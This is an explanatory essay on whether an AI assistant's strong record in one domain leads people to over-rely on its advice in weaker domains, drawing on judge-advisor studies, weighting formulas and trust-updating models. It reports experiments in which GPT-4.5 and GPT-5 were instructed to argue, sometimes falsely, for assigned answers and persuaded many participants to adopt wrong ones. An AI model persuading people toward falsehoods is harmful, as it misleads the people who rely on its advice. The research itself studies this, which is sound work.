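# Whether a strong track record leads people to overweight AI advice in weaker domains

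## What does it mean to give advice too much weight?

A general-purpose AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude gives advice on nearly any subject, but its accuracy varies by subject. People who use such a system for long enough form a view of how often it is right, based on the tasks they have brought to it. A good record on one kind of task may lead them to follow the system too readily on another. Psychologists have run experiments on advice since the 1990s, at first mostly with human advisors and later with algorithms too, and these experiments provide a way to define "too readily."

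Suppose a programmer has used an AI assistant for a year to write and repair code. The code works, and she has stopped checking the small things. She is now planning a house extension and asks the assistant how many working days the builders will need. Her own guess is 40. The assistant says 60, although it has no information about these builders and she has never seen how accurate its building estimates are. She settles on 48. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) warns that general-purpose models can foster an "illusion of universal competence" that masks their limits in particular domains. A domain here is a class of questions on which an advisor's accuracy is roughly uniform. Her estimate of 48 doesn't show whether she is under that illusion, because she moved less than halfway towards the advice, and it may have deserved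 more or less weight than that.

### The weight and its benchmark

Her three numbers are exactly what a judge-advisor experiment collects. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate alone, then sees an advisor's estimate, then gives a final one. The weight on advice is how far the judge moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

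For the programmer, the weight is (48 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway toward it, and 1 that she adopted it fully.

To call a weight too high one needs a best weight to compare it with. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive one for the simplest case, in which both parties' estimates are right on average and their errors are independent of each other. If σ is the standard deviation of each party's errors (their typical size, roughly), the best weight on the advice is

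$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{judge}^2}{\sigma_{judge}^2 + \sigma_{advisor}^2}$$

This formula depends only on the advisor's accuracy on the question at hand, relative to the judge's. The advisor's skill at something else matters only as a clue to what σ might be.

Suppose the programmer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 whether she is estimating something about software or something about building work. Suppose the assistant's is 5 for software and 20 for building. Then the best weight is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 in the strong domain and 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2 in the weak one. (It is not zero in the weak one. An independent second opinion cancels some of her own error even when it is half as good as hers.) At any weight w, the mean squared error of her final estimate is $(1-w)^2\sigma_{judge}^2 + w^2\sigma_{advisor}^2$, which gives:

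| Weight on advice | Mean squared error, strong domain | Mean squared error, weak domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 260 |
| 1 (adopt it) | 25 | 400 |

If she uses the software weight of 0.8 for building work, her error is 260, more than two and a half times what it would have been if she had never asked. Splitting the difference between her estimate and the assistant's also leaves her worse off than ignoring the assistant, even though it feels cautious. The break-even point is twice the best weight, or 0.4 here, which is the weight she used. Over many questions like the one about the builders, that weight would make her exactly as accurate as she was alone.

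Bednarik and Schultze also find that weighting one's own estimate and the advice by perceived ability beats both plain averaging and picking whichever estimate seems better, even when the judge misjudges the two parties' relative ability over a sizeable range. Carrying the 0.8 weight into the weak domain falls outside that range. She would be treating the assistant's error variance as 25 when it is 400, sixteen times as large, and would have done better with a plain average.

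Independence is a generous assumption too. If the assistant's training data included the same home-improvement articles that the programmer has read, its errors will tend to go in the same direction as hers. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, set out the more general formula, which goes back to Bates and Granger in 1969. With ρ for the correlation between the two errors, the best weight on advice is

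$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{judge}^2 - \rho\,\sigma_{judge}\sigma_{advisor}}{\sigma_{judge}^2 + \sigma_{advisor}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{judge}\sigma_{advisor}}$$

Positively correlated errors shift the best weights towards whichever party is more accurate. At ρ = 0.25, the programmer's best weights on the advice become 0.875 for software and 0.125 for building, and at ρ = 0.5 they are 1 and 0. Beyond that, the best weight in the weak domain is negative, so she should move *away* from the advice. She should be cautious about doing this, because Radchenko and colleagues show that small mistakes about the inputs change the answer a lot in this region. Shared errors therefore widen the gap between the best weights in the two domains, so carrying a single weight over from one to the other reduces accuracy more.

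People seem to give advice a single weight, at least within one task. In an experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to apply the same weighted average throughout, whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. As a result, they followed it too closely in some cases and not closely enough in others, and their prediction error rose by 20% to 61%. A single weight would also be too high in one of the programmer's two domains and too low in the other. If half her questions are about software and half about building, her best single weight is 0.32, which gives an average squared error of 68, compared with 50 if she uses a separate weight for each domain.

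### Egocentric discounting

People mostly err by giving advice too little weight. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them each question again, with their first answer and another student's answer, and asked for a final answer. Accurate final answers earned a small bonus. The students never learned the correct dates and the advisor changed with every question, so no advisor could build a track record. The average weight on advice was 0.27. The advisors were about as accurate as the students, so a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible. The best weights, which Yaniv calculated from the true dates, averaged 0.44.

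This is egocentric discounting, the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than an equally good opinion from someone else. Students who knew less discounted advice less. The less knowledgeable half gave it a weight of 0.33, and the more knowledgeable half 0.20. Even discounted advice cut the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv attributes the discounting to people being able to inspect the reasons for their own answer but not the reasons behind the advisor's. If he is right, an assistant that supplies fluent reasons with every answer removes part of the cause, whether or not the reasons are good.

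*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* dissents, arguing that discounting advice looks irrational only if one takes a narrow view of the problem. Participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but in life outside it, being too trusting can go very badly. That seems a fair defence of the habit, but it doesn't change how much weight any particular advisor's advice deserves.

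Later experiments find somewhat higher weights than Yaniv did. A meta-analysis of 129 data sets, with 17,296 participants, put the average at 0.39, though signs of publication bias suggest the true figure is a little lower. The best predictor of the weight in the analysis was what participants had been told or shown about the advisor's quality.

When an advisor's ability is uneven, the same weight on its advice can be too low in one domain and too high in another. An average weight of 0.39 is usually read as under-use because the usual benchmark is an advisor as good as the judge. In the programmer's case, however, 0.39 is less than half the best weight for software questions and nearly double the best weight for building questions. If a run of good code leads her to raise the weight to 0.59 in both domains, her squared error falls from 41 to 26 on software questions but rises from 98 to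 156 on building questions. Whether people trust AI too much therefore has to be asked separately for each domain.

The average weight people give to advice can hide quite different behaviour. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies and separated three responses: declining the advice, adopting it whole, and compromising. Compromise was the most common, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. These differences affect the size of people's errors. Someone who adopts the assistant's building estimates 40% of the time and ignores the rest has the same average weight, 0.4, as someone who always moves 40% of the way towards them, but a squared error of 220 rather than 100.

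The other caution is that the weight people give advice depends on how far it is from their first estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their first estimate or very far from it. An advisor will give more far-off answers in a domain where it is weak, so users may give its advice less weight there because of the distance alone, even if they have formed no opinion of its competence in that domain. Close advice also raised people's confidence even when they did not change their estimate, an effect that a weight of 0 does not capture.

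### When the answer is yes or no

A lot of advice isn't numerical, such as whether a wall is load-bearing or a contract clause is enforceable. Experimenters can still record a person's decision before and after the advice, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed did so. The simplest measures are the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

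*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two further ratios that take into account whether the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would equal 1, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

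Say the programmer answers 100 yes-or-no questions about building work and gets 70 right alone, while the assistant gets 60 right, with independent errors. On average, both will be right on 42 questions, only she will be right on 28, only the assistant on 18, and neither on 12. If she always follows the assistant, her relative AI reliance is a perfect 1, her relative self-reliance is 0, and she ends up with 60 right answers instead of 70. If she never follows it, the two ratios swap. Trusting all its advice more can raise the first ratio only by lowering the second. To raise both, she has to tell good advice from bad. The ratios alone also don't show how many right answers she gains or loses by following the assistant. If it got 90 right, always following it would still give ratios of 1 and 0, but she would end up with 90 right answers instead of 70.

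About 10 of the 22 studies used an older scoring method that counts every wrong final answer given after wrong advice as over-reliance. That includes the 12 questions on which the programmer had the same wrong answer before she saw the assistant's. Raees and Papangelis point out that such a score cannot separate mistakes caused by the advice from mistakes the person and the assistant happened to share, so over-reliance rates from different papers may not measure the same thing.

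### From success in one domain to reliance in another

For the programmer's year of good code to distort her building plans, four things have to be true in turn:

1. The assistant performs well in domain A (coding).
2. She comes to believe that it is good at A.
3. Because of that, she expects more of it in domain B (building work).
4. Because she expects more, she relies on it more in B.

Any step in this chain can fail. She might not notice how good or bad the code is. She might see coding as a separate skill that is no guide to anything else, or she might treat it as evidence of general ability, which it may be to some degree.

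How good people expect advice to be does not fully determine how much they rely on it, though this link is often taken for granted. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models trust as the precision that a person *believes* an advisor to have. The person then weights the advice using the formula for the best weight, but with believed errors in place of real ones, so a mistaken belief leads to a mistaken decision. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as an action rather than a feeling, and note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Someone may distrust an assistant and still use its answer because the builders need a date by Friday. The reverse also happens. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game with 69 participants, some never sought a personal AI's advice when getting it took an extra step. A survey that asks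 people how good they think an AI is at B therefore measures their belief, but not what they would do with its advice.

Even after measuring the weight someone gives the AI's advice in B, we need to compare it with two others. The first is the weight the same sort of person would give without having seen the AI succeed at A, and the difference is the spillover. The second is the best weight for B, and anything above that is over-reliance. Suppose the programmer would have given the assistant's building estimates a weight of 0.1 had she never seen it write code, and now gives them 0.4. The spillover is 0.3. The best weight is 0.2, so the first 0.1 of spillover cut her squared error from 85 to 80, and the remaining 0.2 raised it to 100. Her neighbour has never seen the assistant write code, and his own guesses about building work are as accurate as hers. He might also give its estimates a weight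 of 0.4, because he gives that much to anyone's advice. He would then over-rely on the assistant as much as she does, with no spillover.

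## How does an advisor's past accuracy change the weight its advice gets?

The programmer's trust in her assistant's code can carry over to building work only if a good record changes how people treat advice. For nearly 30 years, psychologists have studied whether it does, almost always in cases where the advice and the record concern the same kind of question. Most of their evidence is about behaviour, though some experiments also ask people how much they trust the advisor.

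Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, varied experience rather than a record of right and wrong answers. They gave people low, medium or high training on a task, then stopped the feedback and offered advice. Everyone took more advice from advisors more experienced than themselves, and took more as the difference in experience grew, which fits the formula for the best weight.

Factors other than the advisor's record also affected the weight. Even experienced people took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely. Experienced people also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share the responsibility when a mistake would be serious. So advice can get much more weight even when the advisor's record hasn't changed. The programmer might rely more on the assistant's building estimates simply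 because a house extension costs more than most bugs.

### Why a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how people form a view of an advisor as they receive advice. Three of their studies measured how much weight people gave the advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. People showed the usual egocentric discounting, giving their own opinions more weight than the advisor's. They also formed a view of the advisor quickly and then revised it unevenly. Yaniv and Kleinberger conclude that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

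Part of this needs no special psychology. Suppose the programmer expects the assistant to be right with probability p, and holds that view as firmly as if it came from n earlier questions. After one more question, a simple rule for updating her expectation is

$$p_{new} = \frac{np + 1}{n + 1} \text{ if it was right,} \qquad p_{new} = \frac{np}{n + 1} \text{ if it was wrong}$$

Suppose a user expects an advisor to be right with probability p, and gives that expectation the weight of n earlier answers. A right answer then raises her expectation by (1 − p)/(n + 1), and a wrong one lowers it by p/(n + 1). If she expects 80% accuracy and n is 9, a right answer raises her expectation to 82% and a wrong one lowers it to 72%. The wrong answer changes her expectation four times as much because she already expected a right one. The two changes are equal when she expects 50% accuracy, and below that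 a right answer changes her expectation more than a wrong one.

Under the same rule, if someone's estimate of an advisor's accuracy starts at 50%, it takes exactly as many errors to bring it back there as it took right answers to raise it. People who drop an advisor after fewer errors than that are giving errors extra weight. Researchers who study algorithm aversion test whether people do this more to machines than to other people. An advisor that starts with a high reputation will seem to lose trust faster than it gains it whether or not people give errors extra weight, so a steep fall after an error doesn't by itself show that they do.

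### Learning about an advisor without feedback

The updating rule assumes that people learn the correct answer after they decide (ground-truth feedback), but a lot of advice comes without it. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) tested whether people can tell good advisors from bad ones without this feedback.

Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. The difficulty adapted to each person so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each answer, one of four virtual advisors gave an opinion in a recorded voice, and the participant answered again. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

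The more accurate advisors had more influence in both groups, and Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between people who heard the tone and people who didn't. Their explanation is that people use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy. If the judge is right with probability a, the advisor with probability b, and their errors are independent, they give the same answer with probability

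$$\text{agreement} = ab + (1 - a)(1 - b)$$

Someone who is right 71% of the time will agree with the better advisors on 63% of questions and with the worse ones on 54%. The advisors differ by 20 points in accuracy but only about 8 in how often they agree with this person. People saw each advisor about 100 times, which is enough to notice some of that difference. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people also take their own confidence into account, so an advisor who contradicts an answer they feel sure of loses more trust than one who contradicts a guess.

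*Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter, repeated the dots task online without feedback on the advised answers. The 50 participants analysed improved their accuracy by about 3 percentage points with advice from an advisor that was 80% accurate, but did not improve with one that was 60% accurate.

Agreement is a guide to an advisor's accuracy only when the advisor's errors are independent of the judge's. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung removed that independence by creating an advisor who was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, because she tended to make the same mistakes. She agreed with 79% of a participant's right answers and 83% of the wrong ones, so her agreement was, if anything, slight evidence that the participant was wrong. Another advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. Among people who didn't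 hear the tone, trust ratings followed agreement, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accurate advisors did influence these people's answers somewhat more, although agreement had the larger effect. Even people who heard the tone trusted advisors more when the advisors agreed with them.

A third experiment kept accuracy and overall agreement the same across advisors and varied when each advisor agreed. People who didn't hear the tone gave the highest ratings to the advisor who mostly agreed when they already felt sure, although only her lead over a neutral advisor was statistically reliable. People who heard the tone preferred the advisor who mostly agreed when they were unsure. That advisor was the most useful of the three, because people need support most when they are in doubt.

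People who have learned from the same sources as their assistant may share its errors. Shared errors lower the weight that a weaker advisor's advice deserves, but they also make the advisor agree with people more often, which leads them to give its advice more weight. If the programmer and the assistant have both learned the same wrong rule of thumb about foundations, she will see its answer as a reason to trust it.

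The agreement formula also shows that this kind of learning is slow. The gap in agreement between two advisors is 2a − 1 times the gap in their accuracy. The programmer gets 70% of yes-or-no building questions right by herself, so she would agree with a 60%-accurate assistant on 54% of them and with a 90%-accurate one on 66%. She would need roughly 65 questions to distinguish that gap from chance, using twice the standard error as the test, but only about 10 if she found out the right answers. Agreement is least informative in the subjects where she most needs advice, because if she were only guessing, she would agree with any assistant half the time, however accurate it was.

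### Five conversations with a language model

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people respond to a conversational AI's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and people got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

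In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The experimenters told it to argue for whichever answer they assigned and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Jones and colleagues' persuasion rate is the share of people who then adopted its answer, which is the switch fraction from the previous section.

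The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in the second never saw it. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. Its fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model always argued for a wrong answer on it. This experiment also dropped the mixed record.

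| Fifth question | Persuaded after 4 right out of 4 | After 2 right out of 4 | After 0 right out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure answer, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct answer, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct answer, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, the record clearly mattered. The difference between four right and none right was statistically reliable in both experiments, although it was less certain that the mixed record fell in between. Without feedback, the record made no reliable difference. Even the 10-point gap in the last row, which is opposite to the expected direction, was not reliable.

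The 61% in the first row is surprising. Someone with hardly any initial view of the model might expect it to be right 50% of the time, based on the equivalent of two past questions. Under the updating rule, she should expect it to be right 83% of the time after four right answers, 50% after a mixed record and 17% after four errors. If her own answer is a pure guess, she should switch after the perfect record, toss a coin after the mixed one and keep her answer after the errors. Compared with this benchmark, excess switching is greatest after the bad record.

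Some of the 61% is noise. Jones and colleagues estimate that people were so unsure of these answers that about 40% would have switched by chance. The rest may come from what people thought of the model beforehand. If someone expects 80% accuracy, and holds that expectation as firmly as if it were based on seven or more earlier questions, she will still think the model is more likely right than wrong after four straight errors. Regular chatbot users could easily have a prior belief that strong. It would probably be based on quite different questions, so it may be an example of the spillover that nobody measured here.

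Students in that group also said they distrusted the model, even though most had just followed its advice. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the model with the perfect record.

### Why people learned nothing without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung's agreement rule predicts the flat second row of the table, even though their own participants did learn without feedback. Jones and colleagues built the first four conversations from two questions that the participant had got right with high confidence and two that they had got wrong with high confidence. A model that is always right agrees with the participant on the two they got right, and a model that is always wrong agrees on the two they got wrong. Both models agree half the time, and the participant feels about equally sure throughout, so neither agreement nor confidence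 helps the participant judge the model's accuracy. Jones and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the result.

Poor advice could be easy to spot in Yaniv and Kleinberger's task, where people estimated the dates of events and an advisor gave a best guess with a range around it. A guess of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution would immediately show that the advisor was ignorant, as would a range of nine centuries. A two-choice answer shows neither the size of the error nor the advisor's uncertainty, and a fluent argument may hide any remaining signs of ignorance. Where the advice came in conversations, people also had only four to learn from, compared with about 100 encounters with each of Pescetelli and Yeung's advisors.

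So the result applies most directly to subjects in which people's confidence is a poor guide to the truth. The 30 questions were an extreme case, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A programmer's confidence will usually be more reliable than that when she reads a wrong claim about her own code, but it might not be when the claim is about building work.

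People were somewhat able to tell when the model was wrong. In the first conversation, before the model had any record, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood (pooling the first two experiments). Yet the students who had resisted its false arguments early on were just as willing to follow it on the fifth question. Those without feedback also thought the always-wrong model was wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 7), but this small difference in belief didn't change their behaviour. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

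### How a good record makes wrong advice persuasive

In the first experiment, the model was right on the fifth question for only about half the participants, whatever its record. Among those given a wrong answer, 96% adopted it after a perfect record and 71% after a mixed one. These people had been close to guessing, so they had little basis for rejecting the advice. In the third experiment, a harder test, two thirds of the students who had seen a perfect record with feedback gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

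Following the model was a sensible bet. By the fifth conversation, feedback had shown people that the model was right four times out of four and that their own confident answers were right only two times out of four. Given that record, the same updating rule puts the model's chance of being right in a disagreement at 83%. People were wrong because the experimenters had changed the model's accuracy without warning. This is over-reliance in the sense that people followed wrong advice, but they did so because they had learned the record correctly.

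A good record makes advice more persuasive even when the advisor gives no reasons. In the third experiment, some students got only a one-line message stating which answer was correct, instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% of them followed the final, wrong message if the earlier messages had been right, compared with 6% if the earlier messages had been wrong. Conversation persuaded more people overall (42% against 17%), but Jones and colleagues found no reliable evidence that it increased the record's effect. The simplest interpretation is that a good record and a fluent argument add to persuasion separately.

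Knowing the subject may protect people from wrong advice, but the evidence is mixed. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a model arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood when the participant was 90% confident, but only about 1 point when the participant was 50% confident. Most of this advantage came from people who were confidently correct and harder to persuade. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were a little more accurate at the start but no better at resisting the model. On a subject she barely knows, then, the programmer can't expect wrong advice to sound any less convincing than right advice, and she will have little besides the advisor's record to judge it by.

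### Does trust start high, or does it have to be earned?

Jones and colleagues found that persuasion was already high in the first conversation and stayed high without feedback. They had expected people to start out wary of the model and trust it more as it proved reliable. In their fourth experiment, they examined this result more closely and compared the model with human advisors.

The study recruited adults in the United States online, with an average age of 37. Of the 386 people in the analysis, 263 made the decisions and the others served as advisors, with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. GPT-5 replaced the older model. Everyone got feedback, and the advisor's record was either perfect or mixed. People were about as confident on the fifth question as on the first four, which makes the first and last conversations easier to compare. The decision-makers were not told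 whether their advisor was a person or a machine, but 94% of those who talked to the model guessed correctly.

A good record helped the model much more than it helped human advisors. The model persuaded 90% of people on the fifth question after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be chance, so being right doesn't always make an advisor more persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see a machine as more consistent and so treat its past accuracy as a better guide to its future accuracy. Another possible explanation is that the human advisors lost the benefit of their good records by explaining right answers badly. When arguing for the right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with about 5% for the model.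 The experiment can't separate these explanations.

In the first conversation, before either had a track record, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and human advisors persuaded 50%. With a perfect record, the model persuaded 90%, but this increase was not reliable. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained."

That claim is a bit too strong for their data. As they point out, the model argued for the truth in most of those first conversations but in only half of the last ones, which inflates the starting figure. A fairer starting point is the first conversation in the mixed group, where the model persuaded 74%. From there, a perfect record raised persuasion by 16 points and a mixed one lowered it by 19, although the rise was only marginal in another version of the comparison. In the third experiment, when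 the model had a perfect record, 67% of students followed it if feedback confirmed that record and 38% if it didn't. That comparison wasn't preregistered, and some of the gap must come from students learning that their own answers were unreliable, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that trust can only fall.

The results fit better with trust that rises after right answers and falls faster after errors. If four right answers raised the persuasion rate by 16 points, each raised it by about 4. Two right answers and two errors lowered it by 19 points, so each error must have lowered it by about 13.5, more than three times the gain from a right answer. This estimate is rough, because persuasion rates don't measure beliefs directly and 90% is close to the ceiling. But the ratio is about what the updating rule would give for someone who initially expects the model to be right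 three times in four. The asymmetry that Yaniv and Kleinberger described may here be mostly a consequence of high expectations.

These results all come from a single sitting of five short conversations, with no payment for correct answers. People with money at stake might check more. Three of the four experiments used students at one American university. The assistants' records were also unusually consistent, as few real assistants are wrong every time on a subject. When an assistant is right 80% of the time, people need far more than four answers to find that out.

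The 30 questions covered several subjects, but the model's accuracy depended on the participant's group and not on the subject. The questions therefore form one domain by the definition used here, and participants had no chance to learn that the model was better at some subjects than others. They carried the model's record forward from earlier questions to later ones within that domain. The sudden drop in accuracy on the fifth question still resembles what happens when the programmer switches from asking about code to asking about builders, except that she can see the subject change and the students had no such warning. How much she should then discount the record depends on how closely skill at one subject correlates with skill at the other.

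## How much should success in one domain raise trust in another?

Suppose a consumer magazine tested several hundred advisors on two subjects, A and B, and printed all the scores. A reader who knew how one particular advisor had done in A, but not in B, could use the other advisors' scores to predict the missing one. If advisors who do well in A usually do well in B, the reader should expect more of this one in B too. If the two scores are unrelated, the reader should expect whatever the average advisor gets. A regression line puts a number on this:

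$$\text{expected accuracy in B} = \mu_B + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,(\text{posterior belief about A} - \mu_A)$$

Here μ is the average accuracy of all the advisors in a domain, and σ is the standard deviation of their accuracies, or roughly how much they differ. (In the formula for the best weight on advice, σ instead meant the size of one party's errors.) The symbol ρ is the correlation across advisors between skill in A and skill in B. If ρ is 0, skill in A doesn't help predict skill in B, and if ρ is 1, it predicts it perfectly. The posterior belief about A is the accuracy the reader expects in A after seeing the advisor's record there.

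Suppose advisors average 70% accuracy in both domains, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and one advisor has been right 95% of the time in A over a record long enough to rule out luck. If the correlation between accuracy in the two domains (ρ) is 0.5, the reader should expect the advisor's 25-point lead over the average in A to shrink by half in B, for an accuracy of 82.5%. If ρ is 0.2, the expected accuracy is 75%. The record in A justifies raising trust in B to the expected level, but no further.

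Most records are short, and short records partly reflect luck. The updating rule from the previous section accounts for this by treating a prior belief as if it came from n earlier answers. If advisors' accuracy has a mean (μ) of 70% and a standard deviation (σ) of 15 points, then n = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, or about 8.3. Ten answers can't be exactly 95% right, so the table shows records of 9 and 10 correct answers.

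| Record in A | Expected accuracy in A | In B, if ρ = 0.2 | In B, if ρ = 0.5 | In B, if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 9 right out of 10 | 81% | 72% | 75% | 79% |
| 10 right out of 10 | 86% | 73% | 78% | 83% |
| 95 right out of 100 | 93% | 75% | 82% | 88% |
| 95% right, unlimited record | 95% | 75% | 82.5% | 90% |

After ten good answers, trust in B should rise by 5 to 8 points if ρ = 0.5, about half the rise an unlimited record would justify.

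The advisor's record in A matters only to the extent that it differs from other advisors' records. If every coding assistant is right 95% of the time, the programmer learns nothing about her assistant's building advice from its coding record, however strong the correlation. The average in B also matters. If the typical assistant were right about building only 40% of the time, the star coder in the example would have an expected accuracy of 52.5% at ρ = 0.5, which is much better than average but still poor.

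### Why some spillover is rational

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, expect that rational users "would reset their beliefs" when they take the same AI system to a new task. By the formula, a full reset is right only if the abilities are unrelated or the system was exactly average at the old task. Their participants carried over roughly 0.3 of each point of expected accuracy. If systems vary equally in both domains, that is the correct amount when ρ is 0.3, too much when ρ is 0.1 and too little when ρ is 0.6. A positive slope alone therefore doesn't show that participants made an error. To show that, we would need to know ρ, or at least what the participants had reason to think it was.

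Trust can carry over from one domain to another for good reason and still end in over-reliance. The programmer gets 70% of yes-or-no building questions right alone. If she expects the same of an average assistant, then when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Once the assistant's code has raised her expectation to 82.5%, she should side with it every time they disagree. If it is actually right only 60% of the time on building, she will then do worse than she would alone. Her reasoning was sound given what she knew, but she was unlucky in her assistant. Across many programmers and assistants, the same policy would improve accuracy. An experiment that gives everyone an advisor who is strong in domain A and weak in domain B will always make the policy look like a mistake.

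### Direct evidence soon takes over

A long record in A can greatly change the advisor's expected accuracy in B, but it removes very little of the uncertainty. With unlimited evidence from A, the standard deviation of the advisor's possible accuracy in B falls from 15 points to 15√(1 − ρ²), which is still 13 points if ρ is 0.5. Checking nρ²/(1 − ρ²) answers in B against the truth would reduce the standard deviation by the same amount. With n at 8.3 as before, that is about three answers if ρ is 0.5, fifteen if ρ is 0.8, and less than one if ρ is 0.2.

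Suppose the assistant is right 60% of the time on building. The programmer starts out expecting 82.5%, and her neighbour, who has never seen it write code, expects 70%. They then see ten checked building answers, six of them right. She should now expect about 70% and he should expect 65%. After fifty answers with thirty right, they should expect 63% and 61%, so her experience of its coding hardly affects her estimate any more. A gap that stayed wide after dozens of checked answers would be much better evidence of irrational spillover than a gap at the start.

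All this assumes that she can check the answers in B, which may be the hardest part. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper in epistemology, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and past track records. He thinks the track record may be the novice's best source. (Arguments are a weaker one, partly because a quick, smooth reply may reflect polish more than knowledge.)

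Goldman asks how novices could judge an expert's track record if they can't tell whether the expert's answers are right. He replies that a novice may be unable to check an answer at one time but able to at another. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to. A person who can't repair an air conditioner can see that it works again after the repair. Because a repairer could have tried so many things, a run of successful repairs is unlikely to be luck.

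A programmer can check an AI's code right away by running it. If she asks the AI how long a building job will take, she can't check the estimate until the builders have left. By then she has made her plans, and she has only one data point. People will often have the longest records of an AI's performance in domains where its answers are easy to check, and will be tempted to rely on those records in domains where checking is hard.

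Goldman's novice verifies expertise in a domain from a record in that same domain. Goldman also extends trust to other people in the same subject, such as those a proven expert has trained, because they will have similar information and methods. The same reasoning could apply across subjects to the extent that they draw on the same information and methods. Coding and construction planning both involve splitting a job into steps and noticing which must come first, but construction planning also requires knowledge that coding doesn't, such as how long plaster takes to dry.

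Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) suggests, half in jest, choosing economists by whether they accepted an early settlement of the Americas when that was a fringe view, since skill at weighing evidence should carry over to other fields. This assumes a high ρ. Huang's *Track Records* allows that success in making electric cars might be evidence about electric helicopters, but mainly argues that records can mislead even within one domain. In Huang's simulation, agents estimate the bias of a coin and can see how accurate everyone's past predictions were. Those who also adopt the views of the best predictors end up less accurate than those who use only their own data, because the group settles too early on the opinions of a few.

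### How closely do AI abilities go together?

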